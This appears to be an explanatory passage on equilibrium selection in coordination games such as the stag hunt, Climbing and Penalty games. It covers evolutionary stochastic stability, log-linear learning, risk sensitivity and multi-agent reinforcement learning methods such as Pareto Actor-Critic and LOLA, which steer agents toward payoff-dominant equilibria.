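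However, the population can take a very long time to reach the long-run outcome. If each of the 100 hunters errs 1% of the time, 34 simultaneous mistakes happen about once in 3 × 10⁴¹ periods, so a population that starts by hunting stag would in practice keep hunting stag. The calculation is correct in the limit but is little help in predicting the behavior of any population that people could observe.

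Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that the wait can be much shorter if people play only against their neighbours. Suppose the 100 hunters stand in a circle and each plays against the two beside them. A hunter with one neighbour who hunts hare faces Stag with a frequency of 1/2, below the 2/3 needed to make Stag the better choice, and so switches to Hare. If two adjacent hunters choose Hare by mistake, each gives the other a reason to continue, their outer neighbours join them, and the whole circle hunts hare within 49 periods. But a group of stag hunters surrounded by hare hunters shrinks from both ends.

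### Log-linear learning and the potential function

So far, every mistake has had the same probability, however much payoff the player loses by it. In log-linear learning, mistakes that lose less payoff are more likely. Zhang, Zardini and colleagues (2024) describe the rule in *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In each period, one randomly chosen player reconsiders while the others repeat their last actions. That player picks each action with a probability proportional to ε raised to the power of minus the action's payoff, where ε is between 0 and 1. If ε is close to 1, the choice is almost random, and as ε goes to zero, it becomes a best reply.

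Suppose two hunters are both hunting stag and one reconsiders. The payoffs are 4 for Stag and 3 for Hare, so the weights are ε⁻⁴ and ε⁻³, and the hunter switches to Hare with probability about ε. If both are hunting hare, the weights are ε⁻² for Hare and 1 for Stag, and the hunter switches to Stag with probability about ε². The exponents, 1 and 2, are the deviation losses. Zhang and colleagues call such an exponent the resistance of a move. After either switch, the hunters' choices differ, and whichever hunter reconsiders next will almost certainly switch to match the other.

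Games with a potential function have a simple formula for the long-run outcome. A potential function is a single function whose change equals the payoff change of any player who switches action alone. The stag hunt has one:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 1 | 0 |
| Hare | 0 | 2 |

For example, a hunter who switches from Hare to Stag gains 1 if the other hunts stag, and the function rises from 0 to 1. If the other hunts hare, the hunter who switches loses 2, and the function falls from 2 to 0.

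Under log-linear learning, the long-run share of time at each outcome is proportional to ε^(−potential). With ε at 0.1, the weights are 100 for joint Hare, 10 for joint Stag and 1 for each mismatch, so the hunters spend about 89% of the time at joint Hare and 9% at joint Stag. With ε at 0.01, they spend 99% of the time at joint Hare. As ε goes to zero, the share of time at the outcome with the highest potential approaches 100%.

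This outcome is risk-dominant in every 2×2 game that has two strict equilibria and a potential function. It may not have the highest payoffs. In the stag hunt, for example, the equilibrium with the higher potential has the lower payoffs. In a common-payoff game, though, the shared payoff is a potential function, so log-linear learning selects the best joint outcome. Zhang and colleagues also discuss rules designed to reach efficient outcomes in other games, and they extend both these rules and log-linear learning to stochastic games.

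### Do the mistake rates decide the result?

The results for populations assume that every player errs at the same rate in every state. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, question this assumption. The usual explanation for mistakes is that players are experimenting, but hunters who earn 4 have less reason to experiment than hunters who earn 2. Players may also err more in complicated situations, or less when errors reduce their payoffs more.

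In the population of 100, suppose the error rate is ε when at most 66 hunters hunt stag and ε³ when more do. Leaving joint Hare still takes 67 mistakes, which has a probability of order ε⁶⁷. Leaving joint Stag takes only 34, but each is rarer, so the probability is of order (ε³)³⁴ = ε¹⁰². The population now spends almost all its time hunting stag. In a large population, this reversal happens with any exponent above 2 in place of 3. In Bergin and Lipman's own example, where the deviation losses are 4 and 6, the critical exponent is 3/2.

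Their main theorem is much more general. It covers any adjustment process without mistakes and any description of how mistakes affect play. For any long-run pattern of behaviour that the process could sustain, some set of error rates, all shrinking to zero, leads to that pattern or as close to it as one likes. In the stag hunt, suitable rates can select joint Stag, joint Hare or any division of time between the two. Adding small mistakes therefore rules out none of these patterns unless one restricts how the rates vary between states.

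Which equilibrium is selected depends on how quickly the error rates shrink relative to one another. If hunters always err ten times as often at joint Hare as at joint Stag, the population still ends up at joint Hare as both rates go to zero. One can therefore defend the original result by arguing that mistakes are pure noise and that their rates should shrink at the same speed everywhere. Bergin and Lipman reply that such arguments cannot be settled without a model of what mistakes are and why players make them.

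Log-linear learning is one such model, and it selects joint Hare even though its error rates shrink at different speeds. In *Evolutionary Selection of an Equilibrium*, Feinberg (1994) lets mutation rates vary at random and finds that a population playing a 2×2 game evolves towards the risk-dominant equilibrium if high rates are possible but very unlikely. Both results replace an assumption about mistakes with a more detailed one, but neither shows that real learners satisfy it.

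### Luck in matching

The result also depends on how players are matched and how they learn from the results. The hunters above respond to the mix of choices in the whole population. *Efficient equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching* (Robson and Vega-Redondo, 1996) instead pairs players at random and lets them move towards whichever strategy actually earned more on average. In symmetric 2×2 coordination games, this process selects the efficient equilibrium rather than the risk-dominant one as the mistake rate goes to zero.

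The stag hunt shows why. Suppose all 100 hunters are hunting hare and two switch to Stag by mistake. If chance pairs those two together, they earn 4 each while everyone else earns 2. Stag then has the higher average payoff, so others copy it. Two mistakes and a lucky pairing are enough to move the population away from joint Hare, however large it is.

Leaving joint Stag takes many more mistakes. A few mistaken hare hunters earn at most 3 each, while most stag hunters still earn 4. Hare gets the higher average only if enough stag hunters end up with nothing. Even if every mistaken hare hunter meets a stag hunter, this takes 21 mistakes out of 100, which brings the average of the other 79 hunters down to about 2.94. Leaving joint Hare takes only 2 mistakes, so joint Stag is stochastically stable.

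This depends on a few lucky pairs being able to influence everyone. If the mistake rate stays fixed while the population grows, many players will hunt stag by mistake, and most of them will meet hare hunters and earn nothing. Their average payoff then approaches the expected payoff, and Stag does better only when more than two thirds of the population hunt stag. Miękisz finds in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players* that long-run behaviour depends on both the population's size and its level of mutation. The result depends on whether one first lets the mistakes vanish or first lets the population grow.

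### Three or more hunters

With two players, payoff noise, equal mistake rates and Harsanyi and Selten's definition of risk dominance all select the same equilibrium. With more players, they can select different ones. In the larger stag hunt described earlier, Stag yields 1 if all *n* players choose it and 0 otherwise, while Hare always yields *x*, which is between 0 and 1.

As before, under Harsanyi and Selten's prior each player chooses Stag with probability 1 − *x*, so joint Stag risk-dominates joint Hare if (1 − *x*)ⁿ⁻¹ is greater than *x*.

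If the players instead observe *x* with small errors, those who observe more than 1 choose Hare, and iterated dominance again lowers the boundary. A player whose observation is exactly at the boundary doesn't know how their error ranks among the *n* errors. Each rank is equally likely, so the probability that all the others observed less, and may therefore choose Stag, is 1/*n*. Stag is therefore worth at most 1/*n* to this player, and the boundary falls to *x* = 1/*n*. The argument from below stops at the same point, which is 0.333 for three players.

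Log-linear learning leads to the same cut-off. This game has a potential function that is 0 when nobody hunts stag and 1 − *nx* when everybody does, so joint Stag has the higher potential exactly when *x* is below 1/*n*. Van Damme points out that the two methods also agree if smaller groups have some chance of catching the stag. Both then compare *x* with the average payoff from Stag over every number of stag hunters from one to *n*. With three hunters, if two hunting stag together could earn 1/2 each, the average would be (0 + 1/2 + 1)/3, and the cut-off would rise from 1/3 to 1/2.

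Counting equally likely mistakes in a large population gives a third answer. Suppose hunters form random groups of *n* and respond to the expected payoff. Stag is worth choosing if the share of stag hunters, raised to the power *n* − 1, is above *x*. Joint Stag is stochastically stable if Stag becomes worth choosing when less than half the population hunts stag, so *x* must be below (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹. For three players, the cut-off is 0.25, the same as under Güth and Kalkofen's rule.

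| Players | Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance | Payoff noise and log-linear learning | Equally likely mistakes in a large population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.382 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.276 | 0.200 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 0.176 | 0.100 | 0.002 |

If each of three hunters can get 0.35 from hunting hare, only Harsanyi and Selten's definition favours Stag. A hunter who holds Harsanyi and Selten's prior puts the probability that both partners hunt stag at 0.65² ≈ 0.42, whereas a hunter at the boundary under payoff noise puts it at 1/3. If hunting hare yields 0.3, payoff noise and log-linear learning favour Stag too, but equally likely mistakes favour Hare, because the hunters would switch to Stag only if at least about 55% of the population hunted stag.

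David Frankel, Stephen Morris and Ady Pauzner studied games with any number of players and actions in which each player wants to choose a higher action when the others do. As the errors vanish, iterated dominance still leaves a single outcome, but with more than two actions that outcome may depend on fine details of how the errors are distributed. Their paper also gives conditions on the payoffs under which the outcome does not depend on the distribution.

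## Why do reinforcement learners often settle on an equilibrium that is worse for everyone?

The results on mistakes in populations describe the very long run, but engineers usually train a group of agents once, from policies that are close to random. In the stag hunt, Hare is the better choice against a random partner, and each agent that moves towards Hare gives the other more reason to do the same. The agents then earn 2 each instead of 4. The outcome is often, but not always, the risk-dominant equilibrium.

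### How random play favours Hare

Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, work through the process for two policy-gradient agents in the stag hunt. If both agents start by choosing each action with probability 1/2, each averages 2 from Stag and 2.5 from Hare, so their first updates make Hare more likely. Hare's advantage then grows from 0.5 to 0.8 when the partner's probability of hunting stag falls to 0.4, and to 2 when the partner never hunts stag.

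Each agent correctly raises its expected reward given what its partner currently does, but early in training the partner acts mostly at random.

Common training methods prolong this phase by adding randomness, which agents need to discover good actions. Many algorithms add an entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for keeping its policy random. Others make each agent act at random for some fraction ε of the time. A partner who otherwise always hunts stag then hunts stag with probability 1 − ε/2, so Stag is the better reply only if ε is below 2/3. By the time ε has fallen that far, the agents may already have learned to hunt hare.

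Shcherbinin and colleagues measured how often plain policy gradient avoids the worse equilibrium in a stag hunt. They started the agents from each point on a 21 × 21 grid of probabilities of hunting stag, and the agents reached cooperation from 27.0% of the points. Raising the learning rate barely changed this share, which was then 27.2%.

This is more than the 2/9 (22%) calculated earlier for learners that adjust their probabilities directly. Agents like those of Shcherbinin and colleagues adjust an unbounded number, which a formula converts into a probability. With this method, an agent that is almost certain to choose one action changes its behaviour slowly. Agents that start by hunting stag with probabilities 0.4 and 0.9 end up hunting hare if they adjust the probabilities directly, but if they adjust the underlying numbers, the second agent keeps hunting stag long enough for the first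 to join it. When agents adjust the underlying numbers and the payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 0, the stag basin covers about 30% of the square.

Even 30% overstates the chance that both agents learn to hunt stag in ordinary training, because the grid weights every starting point equally. Two agents with identical starting policies need to begin by hunting stag with probability above 2/3, and a typical new policy starts close to 1/2.

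Researchers call this failure relative overgeneralisation, a term that Christianos and colleagues trace to a 2004 thesis by Paul Wiegand. It happens when agents settle on a worse equilibrium because its actions earn a higher average reward across the actions a partner might take, while the better equilibrium's actions earn more only if the partner also plays its part in that equilibrium.

### The Climbing game

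In 1998 Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier introduced a game in which the problem is more severe. Both players always receive the same payoff, so they have no conflict of interest. Player 1 chooses the row and player 2 the column.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Joint A and joint B are both strict equilibria, and joint A is better for both players. Joint C is not an equilibrium, because player 2 can raise the payoff from 5 to 6 by switching to B. But C is by far the best action against a partner who picks at random.

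| Action | Player 1's average | Player 2's average |
|---|---|---|
| A | −6.3 | −6.3 |
| B | −7.7 | −5.7 |
| C | 3.7 | 1.7 |

Claus and Boutilier compared two kinds of learner. An independent learner estimates the reward from each of its own actions and ignores the partner. A joint-action learner estimates the reward from every pair of actions and also records how often the partner takes each action. It then chooses the action with the highest average reward given those frequencies.

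The players typically settled on joint C first. Player 2 then found that B gave 6 instead of 5, and once player 2 switched, player 1 found that B gave 7 instead of 6. They stayed at joint B because a player who tries A alone gets −30.

The joint-action learners did little better, even though they could learn that joint A gives a payoff of 11. Knowing this doesn't help an agent that weights the payoff by how often its partner has chosen A. Exploration makes this worse. If both players have reached joint A but still act at random for a fraction ε of the time, player 1 does better with C when ε is above 0.52.

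### Failures of deep learning algorithms

In 2021 Georgios Papoudakis and colleagues tested many deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which use neural networks to represent policies and reward estimates, on Claus and Boutilier's Climbing and Penalty games. Many of the algorithms failed to reach the best equilibrium. Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues then tested seven existing algorithms alongside their own. The policy-gradient methods MAA2C and MAPPO both failed to reach the payoff of 11 in the Climbing game. During training, these methods use a shared estimate of how good each state is, based on information from all the agents. But the estimate still reflects the agents' current behaviour, so it doesn't remove the bias against A.

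Other algorithms learn a value for the whole team and split it into a separate value for each agent, so that each agent can choose its own action. The simplest of these, VDN, represents the team's value as the sum of the agents' values. If VDN learns the Climbing game from random play, the best-fitting sum gives each action its average payoff, up to a constant, so both agents choose C and receive 5. No sum can fit this game's payoffs well, because A is worth 11 with one partner action and −30 with another. QPLEX, which can represent a wider range of team values, reached 11 with two players.

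The same problem arises in games with many steps. In one of the tests by Christianos and colleagues, two agents move around a grid and must pick up food together. Both receive 1 if they succeed and −0.6 if either tries alone. Each agent has five actions, so a partner that acts at random while standing in the right place tries to pick up the food a fifth of the time. For a single step, trying then averages 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 = −0.28, while holding back averages −0.12 because the partner sometimes tries alone. Trying is better than holding back only when the partner tries with probability above 0.27. None of the seven existing algorithms earned much more than zero, although a successful pair would earn 1.

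Shcherbinin and colleagues found a similar failure in Overcooked, a game where two cooks prepare soup together. In the layout they used, a counter separates the cooks and neither can make soup alone. They trained agents 25 times with independent PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, and the median final return was zero. Only four runs learned the task to any useful degree. Relative overgeneralisation may be only part of the cause, because random play rarely produces a finished soup.

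### Is this risk dominance?

Results from very simple games fit risk dominance closely. Christianos and colleagues also tested algorithms on all 21 distinct 2×2 games in which each player strictly ranks the four outcomes and both players rank the same outcome first. Fifteen of these games have only one equilibrium, and every algorithm solved them. The other six have two equilibria. MAA2C and independent Q-learning (the deep version of Claus and Boutilier's independent learner) did not solve three of these six consistently across five training runs.

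In those three games, both players' thresholds for choosing the better equilibrium's action are 1/2, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. (One of the published payoff tables repeats a 2 where a strict ranking requires a 3.) In the other three games, at least one player's threshold is 1/4 and neither player's is above 1/2, so the better equilibrium is also risk-dominant. The algorithms therefore succeeded consistently where the better equilibrium was risk-dominant, and failed in some runs where neither was. None of the 21 games includes the harder case, in which the worse equilibrium is risk-dominant, as in the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0.

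Whether risk dominance explains why learners settle on a worse equilibrium in the Climbing game depends on which definition one uses. If the players could choose only A or B, a player who deviated alone from joint A would lose 41, and one who deviated alone from joint B would lose 37. The products of the two players' losses are 1,681 and 1,369, so joint A would be risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant, and risk dominance would not explain the learners' failure to settle on it.

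The product rule is valid only if no third action is a best reply to a mixture of the two equilibria. In the Climbing game, C is the best reply to most such mixtures. The general definition of risk dominance allows for this because it starts from the bicentric prior and follows the tracing procedure.

Suppose player 1 believes that player 2 will choose A with probability *z* and B otherwise. Player 1's expected payoff is then 41*z* − 30 from A, 7 − 37*z* from B and 6 − 6*z* from C. B is best if *z* is below 1/31, A is best if *z* is above 36/47, and C is best in between. If *z* is instead the probability player 2 assigns to player 1 choosing A rather than B, C gives player 2 a payoff of 0 in either case, so it is best when *z* is between 7/37 and 30/41. Treating all values of *z* as equally likely gives the following prior.

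| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Player 2 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.54 |

Against this prior, C is the best reply for both players, so the trace starts at joint C with a payoff of 5. At *t* ≈ 0.86, player 2 switches to B, which would give both players 6. At *t* ≈ 0.91, player 1 also switches to B. The trace ends at joint B with a payoff of 7, so joint B risk-dominates joint A.

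The trace passes through the same three joint actions as Claus and Boutilier's learners, in the same order. Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory would still select joint A, because it applies payoff dominance first. The learners' behaviour matches only the part of the theory that deals with risk.

### Random policies and the bicentric prior

The match in the Climbing game doesn't depend on starting the trace from the bicentric prior. Random policies give each action probability 1/3, which is far from that prior, but a trace from random play also goes from 5 to 6 to 7, with switches at *t* ≈ 0.88 and *t* ≈ 0.92. In the stag hunt, random play gives Stag a probability of 1/2 and the bicentric prior gives it 1/3, and both lead to Hare.

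The two starting points can lead to different equilibria when the players' payoffs differ. In the game used earlier to compare tracing methods, the players get 16 and 1 if both choose A, 5 each if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. Both choosing B is the risk-dominant equilibrium.

Suppose two policy-gradient learners with equal learning rates start with random policies. Player 1's average reward is 8 from A and 2.5 from B, so player 1 moves quickly towards A. Player 2's average reward is 0.5 from A and 2.5 from B, so player 2 moves more slowly towards B. Player 1's probability of A soon passes 5/6, above which A is also better for player 2. Player 2 then starts moving towards A, and they end up at joint A, which is not risk-dominant.

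Dividing player 1's rewards by ten leaves joint B risk-dominant, because the product rule ignores the scale of each player's payoffs. But that scale determines how fast each policy-gradient learner learns. Player 1 now learns more slowly than player 2, and the pair ends up at joint B.

In the Penalty game, the theory and some learners disagree in a different way. Both players again receive the same payoff.

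| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 0 | −100 |

The best outcomes have a payoff of 10 and require one player to choose A and the other C. Against a partner who chooses at random, A and C each average −30 and B averages 2/3, so one would expect both players to settle on B and get 2.

Harsanyi and Selten's full procedure also selects joint B. Payoff dominance eliminates it at first and leaves the two outcomes worth 10, but these are tied because the players have no way to decide who should choose A. The procedure therefore averages them and starts tracing from an even mix of A and C. Against that mix, A and C each average −45 and B yields 0, so the trace ends at joint B.

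Yet Christianos and colleagues found that MAA2C and MAPPO both reached an outcome worth 10. One likely reason is that two learners rarely stay identical. If one agent shifts one percentage point of probability from C to A, C becomes worth 1.1 more to its partner and A 1.1 less. An entropy bonus keeps both agents trying A and C, which gives their differences time to grow. Randomness hurt the agents in the Climbing game, but here it could help them take different roles. Symmetry prevents Harsanyi and Selten's players from using accidental differences this way.

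### Risk dominance is not risk aversion

Christianos and colleagues call joint Hare the "risk-averse equilibrium", but the agents in their example are not risk-averse. Risk aversion means valuing a variable reward at less than its average. These agents compare only average rewards, and they choose Hare because its average is 2.5 and the alternative's is 2. Risk dominance concerns uncertainty about what others will do, and it applies to players who are indifferent to variation in their payoffs.

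Game theorists can separate risk dominance from risk aversion because they assume that payoffs already reflect how players feel about risk. In reinforcement learning, however, an engineer chooses the rewards and can train the agent to maximise something other than their average.

Risk dominance also differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. In the stag hunt, Stag's worst payoff is 0 and Hare's is 2, so the maximin action is Hare. Suppose instead that Hare always pays a fixed amount *s*, while Stag still pays 4 or 0. Hare is then the maximin action whenever *s* is above 0, but joint Hare is risk-dominant only if *s* is above 2. If *s* is 1, a player should choose Stag if the partner does so with probability above 1/4, and a partner choosing at random does so with probability 1/2.

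### Learners that seek or avoid risk

Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, study how attitudes to risk affect which equilibrium a population reaches. Their agents value an uncertain payoff *R* at (1/β) log E[*e*^(β*R*)], where E is the average. When β is close to 0, this value is close to the ordinary average payoff. A positive β makes the agent risk-seeking by giving more weight to high payoffs, while a negative β makes it risk-averse.

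In their model, one randomly chosen agent at a time reconsiders its action and picks the best reply to the population, with occasional mistakes. They prove that every symmetric 2×2 game whose payoff-dominant equilibrium is not the maximin one has a single critical value of β. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is stochastically stable if β is above this value and the population is large enough, and the maximin equilibrium is stochastically stable if β is below it.

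For the stag hunt, the critical value is about 0.28 if all mistakes are equally likely. At that value, an even chance of 4 or 0 is worth the same to an agent as an even chance of 3 or 2, about 2.5. If mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer, as in log-linear learning, the critical value is about 0.42. So a fairly mild taste for risk is enough to make Stag the long-run outcome.

When mistakes are equally likely, risk dominance still determines which equilibrium agents settle on, but it applies to transformed payoffs. For positive β, an agent ranks its actions as if each payoff *R* were replaced by *e*^(β*R*). At the critical value of β, the payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0 become about 3.08, 2.32, 1.75 and 1. The deviation losses, which were 1 at joint Stag and 2 at joint Hare, are now both about 0.75. A higher β makes the loss at joint Stag larger than the loss at joint Hare, so joint Stag becomes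 risk-dominant.

If one equilibrium is both payoff-dominant and maximin, it is stochastically stable for every β. Mohammadi and colleagues also extend part of the result to symmetric games with more actions. They measure the gap between an equilibrium's payoff and the highest payoff any other action could bring. If the gap is positive, the equilibrium is selected in large populations when β is above log 2 divided by the gap. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the stag hunt the gap is 1, so the condition guarantees joint Stag only for β above 0.69, but the exact calculation puts the threshold at 0.28.

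When players prefer different equilibria, their attitudes to risk can also determine who benefits. In a simulation, Mohammadi and colleagues let two populations of 100 agents play a version of the battle of the sexes. As they made the first population more risk-seeking, more runs ended at the equilibrium it preferred. The point at which the outcome changed depended on the second population's attitude to risk.

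People's attitudes to risk may not fit this formula. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, simulate games between AI agents that maximise expected reward and agents that follow prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's model of human choice. Prospect theory measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and gives losses more weight, typically 2.25 times as much. If a hunter regards the 2 from joint Hare as normal, a payoff of 0 feels like a loss. With the usual parameter estimates, and leaving aside the theory's claim that people also misjudge probabilities, this hunter needs to be 83% sure of the partner before choosing Stag, compared with the ordinary threshold of 67%.

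### Cautious agents in a longer stag hunt

Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, tested the effect of risk aversion in a stag hunt. Two agents move around a 9 × 9 grid for 75 steps, pick up stag or hare tokens, and receive a payoff when they interact. The hare tokens are close to where the agents start, and the stag tokens are in the corners. The agents repeatedly compute an equilibrium from their estimates of future reward. In that equilibrium, each agent chooses with some randomness and is cautious about uncertain rewards.

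After training for 5,000 episodes, the least risk-averse pairs learned to hunt stag and earned a combined return of nearly 60 per episode. The most risk-averse pairs learned to hunt hare and earned about 20. Agents without any risk aversion also converged on stag. (In the paper's formula, a higher value of the setting τ means more caution, but in the experiments the cautious agents have the low values.)

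Gonzales and colleagues describe the hare outcome as risk-dominant, but with their payoffs hare is only the maximin choice. A hare hunter gets 2 whatever the partner does, and a player who deviates alone from either equilibrium loses 2, so neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other. This fits the results, because agents that care only about average reward have no reason to avoid stag when the partner is equally likely to hunt either. Risk aversion makes hare the better choice in that case. By the formula of Mohammadi and colleagues, a hunter with β = −1 would need to be 88% sure that the partner will hunt stag before choosing it too.

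The cautious agents did lose less when a partner became unreliable. After training, Gonzales and colleagues made one partner repeat a fixed action some of the time instead of following its policy. The hare hunters kept most of their return, while the stag hunters' return fell sharply as the partner became less reliable. But these losses are relative to each pair's own earlier return. A pair that loses half of a return of 60 still does better than a pair that keeps all of a return of 20, so caution gives a higher return only if the partner is unreliable enough to remove most of the gain from hunting stag.

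## How can learning be steered to the payoff-dominant equilibrium?

Learners that respond to how their partners currently act tend to hunt hare, because a new partner hunts stag too rarely for stag to be the better choice. Researchers have tried to change this by making agents optimistic about their partners, having them account for how their partners learn, controlling when they make mistakes, and altering the rewards. Each approach can lead two learners to hunt stag together, but the approaches rest on different assumptions and can lead to different outcomes in other games.

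### Optimistic learners

In 2001 Michael Littman proposed Friend-Q for games in which the other players are friends. Each agent estimates the long-run reward of every joint action and assumes that the others will choose the actions that maximize its own reward. Stag is worth 4 and Hare 3 under this assumption, so a Friend-Q agent hunts stag regardless of what its partner actually does.

Other methods don't need to track the partner's actions. Lenient learners, which Liviu Panait, Keith Sullivan and Sean Luke introduced in 2006, focus on an action's good results and overlook the bad ones. Hysteretic learners, introduced in 2007, raise their estimate of an action quickly after a good result and lower it slowly after a bad one.

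Suppose a hysteretic hunter lowers its estimates at a tenth of the speed at which it raises them, and its partner hunts stag half the time. The estimate for Stag settles where the upward and downward changes balance, at about 3.6 instead of the true average of 2. The estimate for Hare settles at about 2.9 instead of 2.5, so the hunter chooses Stag. In effect, the hunter multiplies the odds of a good result by ten, so Stag looks better when its partner hunts stag with a probability above 1/6, instead of 2/3.

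Hysteretic learning works much like the risk-seeking that Mohammadi and colleagues studied, and it has a similar drawback. A hysteretic learner can't tell whether a high payoff came from a cooperative partner or from good luck. It would also value a coin toss between 4 and 0 at 3.6, and prefer it to a certain 3.

### Pareto Actor-Critic

Christianos and colleagues built Friend-Q's optimism into Pareto Actor-Critic, a policy-gradient method designed for no-conflict games. In these games, any joint policy that gives one agent its highest possible return does the same for all the others. The stag hunt and all common-payoff games are examples. The best equilibrium of a no-conflict game payoff-dominates every equilibrium with lower returns.

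Let *G*(*a*, *b*) be an agent's expected return when it uses policy *a* and the others use policies *b*. An ordinary learner looks for the *a* that maximises *G*(*a*, *b*) given the *b* that the others are using now. Pareto Actor-Critic looks for the *a* that maximises

max over *b* of *G*(*a*, *b*),

which means that each agent evaluates its own policy as if the others would respond in the way that suits it best. Stag then counts as 4 and Hare as 3, whatever the partner is actually doing. In the Climbing game, where ordinary learners drift towards C, player 1's actions A, B and C count as 11, 7 and 6.

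The method uses a critic network, which estimates the value of each joint action, and an actor network, which chooses an agent's action from that agent's own observations. To update the actor, the algorithm runs the critic on every combination of the other agents' actions and keeps the highest value. Training therefore requires information about all the agents, but the trained agents can act separately.

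In games with many steps, the optimism can inflate the critic's estimates, because the critic values every future state as if the partners would cooperate perfectly. Christianos and colleagues reduced this inflation by using the rewards the agents received over the next few steps and applying the maximum only after that. In the two-agent foraging game described earlier, looking one step ahead gave inflated estimates and much lower returns, while looking two, five or ten steps ahead gave returns close to the maximum of 1. The researchers had no theoretical justification for the change, and with a very large number of steps the critic would again estimate only the returns from the agents' current behavior.

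Pareto Actor-Critic and Friend-Q, which Christianos and colleagues adapted to neural networks, both reached the best equilibrium in all 21 two-by-two no-conflict games, in all five training runs of each game. Both also reached the payoff of 11 in the Climbing game and in a three-player version of it.

The two methods differed more clearly in the longer games. In Boulder Push, two agents on an 8 × 8 grid have to push a boulder to the edge together. They receive 0.1 for each joint push and lose 0.1 when one pushes alone, and the best policies earn 1.35 on average. Pareto Actor-Critic ended with the highest returns. Its returns were negative for the first half of training, which suggests that the agents kept attempting the joint push while they were still being penalized for pushing alone. VDN and a related method, QMIX, also learned the task but coordinated less reliably. In foraging with three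 agents, where some food requires all three, Pareto Actor-Critic earned close to 1, compared with about 0.6 for MAPPO, the best of the existing algorithms.

The maximisation takes much more computation as the number of agents grows. If each agent has five actions, the critic has to check 5 combinations of the others' actions with two agents, 25 with three, and almost two million with ten. Christianos and colleagues therefore also tested an approximation that adds up a value for each agent and a value for each pair of agents. They ran it on combat tasks from the game StarCraft with seven and nine agents, but failed cooperation carries no penalty in those tasks, so the runs tested only whether the method could handle that many agents. The approximation failed in the three-player Climbing game, where the payoff depends on all three actions at once.

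Even if the calculation took less compute, the agents would still have to find the good joint action. Ten agents with four actions each have more than a million joint actions in every state. If only a few of these succeed, random exploration may never produce one.

Optimism is also safe only when the other agents share it. Suppose a lone stag hunter lost 1,000 instead of getting 0. Pareto Actor-Critic would still value Stag at 4 and Hare at 3, even though Stag would pay about −6 on average with a partner who hunted stag 99% of the time. When the players' interests conflict, optimism prevents coordination. In the battle of the sexes, each person would go to their own favourite place and expect the other to come too, so they would never meet.

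### When two outcomes are equally good

Even agents whose interests coincide completely may have several best outcomes to choose from. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that the objective in common-payoff games is unambiguous, and that the remaining difficulty is to make separate agents select the same optimum.

An optimistic learner can fail in the Penalty game, where the best outcomes require one player to choose A and the other C. A Friend-Q agent values both A and C at 10, because it expects its partner to choose whichever of the two it doesn't. Tiny estimation errors then determine which one it picks. Christianos and colleagues found that at every test, Friend-Q agents either earned 10 or received the penalty of −100. If each agent were equally likely to pick A or C, they would do much worse on average than if both chose B.

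Payoff dominance leaves the same tie. Harsanyi and Selten's procedure resolves it by falling back on B, which gives up the payoff of 10.

Pareto Actor-Critic settled on one of the two best outcomes. Christianos and colleagues credit its policy network, which can gradually commit an agent to one action. The objective alone doesn't explain this, because it assigns 10 to both A and C no matter how far the partner has moved towards one of them.

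### Shaping how partners learn

An agent can also account for how its behaviour changes what its partner learns. The best-known early method is LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness"), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. Each agent works out how its policy affects its partner's next update and includes this effect in its gradient.

Suppose that in the stag hunt the first agent hunts stag with probability *x* and its partner with probability *y*. Ordinary policy gradient moves *x* at the rate 3*y* − 2, and the partner moves *y* by η(3*x* − 2), where η is the partner's step size. A small increase in *x* therefore increases the partner's next step towards Stag by 3η times that amount. Each unit increase in *y* raises the first agent's expected payoff by 3*x* + 1, so correcting for this effect adds 3η(3*x* + 1) to its gradient.

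This term is always positive. If both agents hunt stag half the time and η is 0.1, the ordinary gradient is −0.5 and the correction is 0.75, so both agents now move towards Stag.

The correction doesn't favour cooperation in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. An agent that cooperates more therefore gives its partner a stronger reason to defect, so in a single round the correction pushes both agents away from cooperation. In the repeated game, a partner can make its behaviour depend on earlier moves, which gives an agent more ways to shape its partner's learning.

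### Separating the parts of the correction

Shcherbinin and colleagues tested Meta-MAPG, a later member of this family that Dong-Ki Kim and colleagues developed in 2021 to help agents adapt quickly. It takes several future updates into account and adds two terms to the ordinary gradient. The own-learning term accounts for how an agent's current policy affects its own later updates, and the peer-learning term accounts for how that policy affects other agents' updates.

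At a Nash equilibrium no agent can gain by changing its own policy, so the own-learning term is zero. The peer-learning term is generally not zero, because an agent may still benefit if its partner changes policy. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore expected only the peer-learning term to affect which equilibrium the agents reach.

Meta-MAPG raised the share of starting points that led to cooperation in the stag hunt from 27.0% to 42.6% on the grid described earlier. A second experiment compared the cooperation rates of versions with and without each term in 100 runs per game.

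| Method | Stag hunt | Repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| Own-learning term only | 27% | 8% |
| Peer-learning term only | 42% | 32% |
| Both terms | 42% | 37% |

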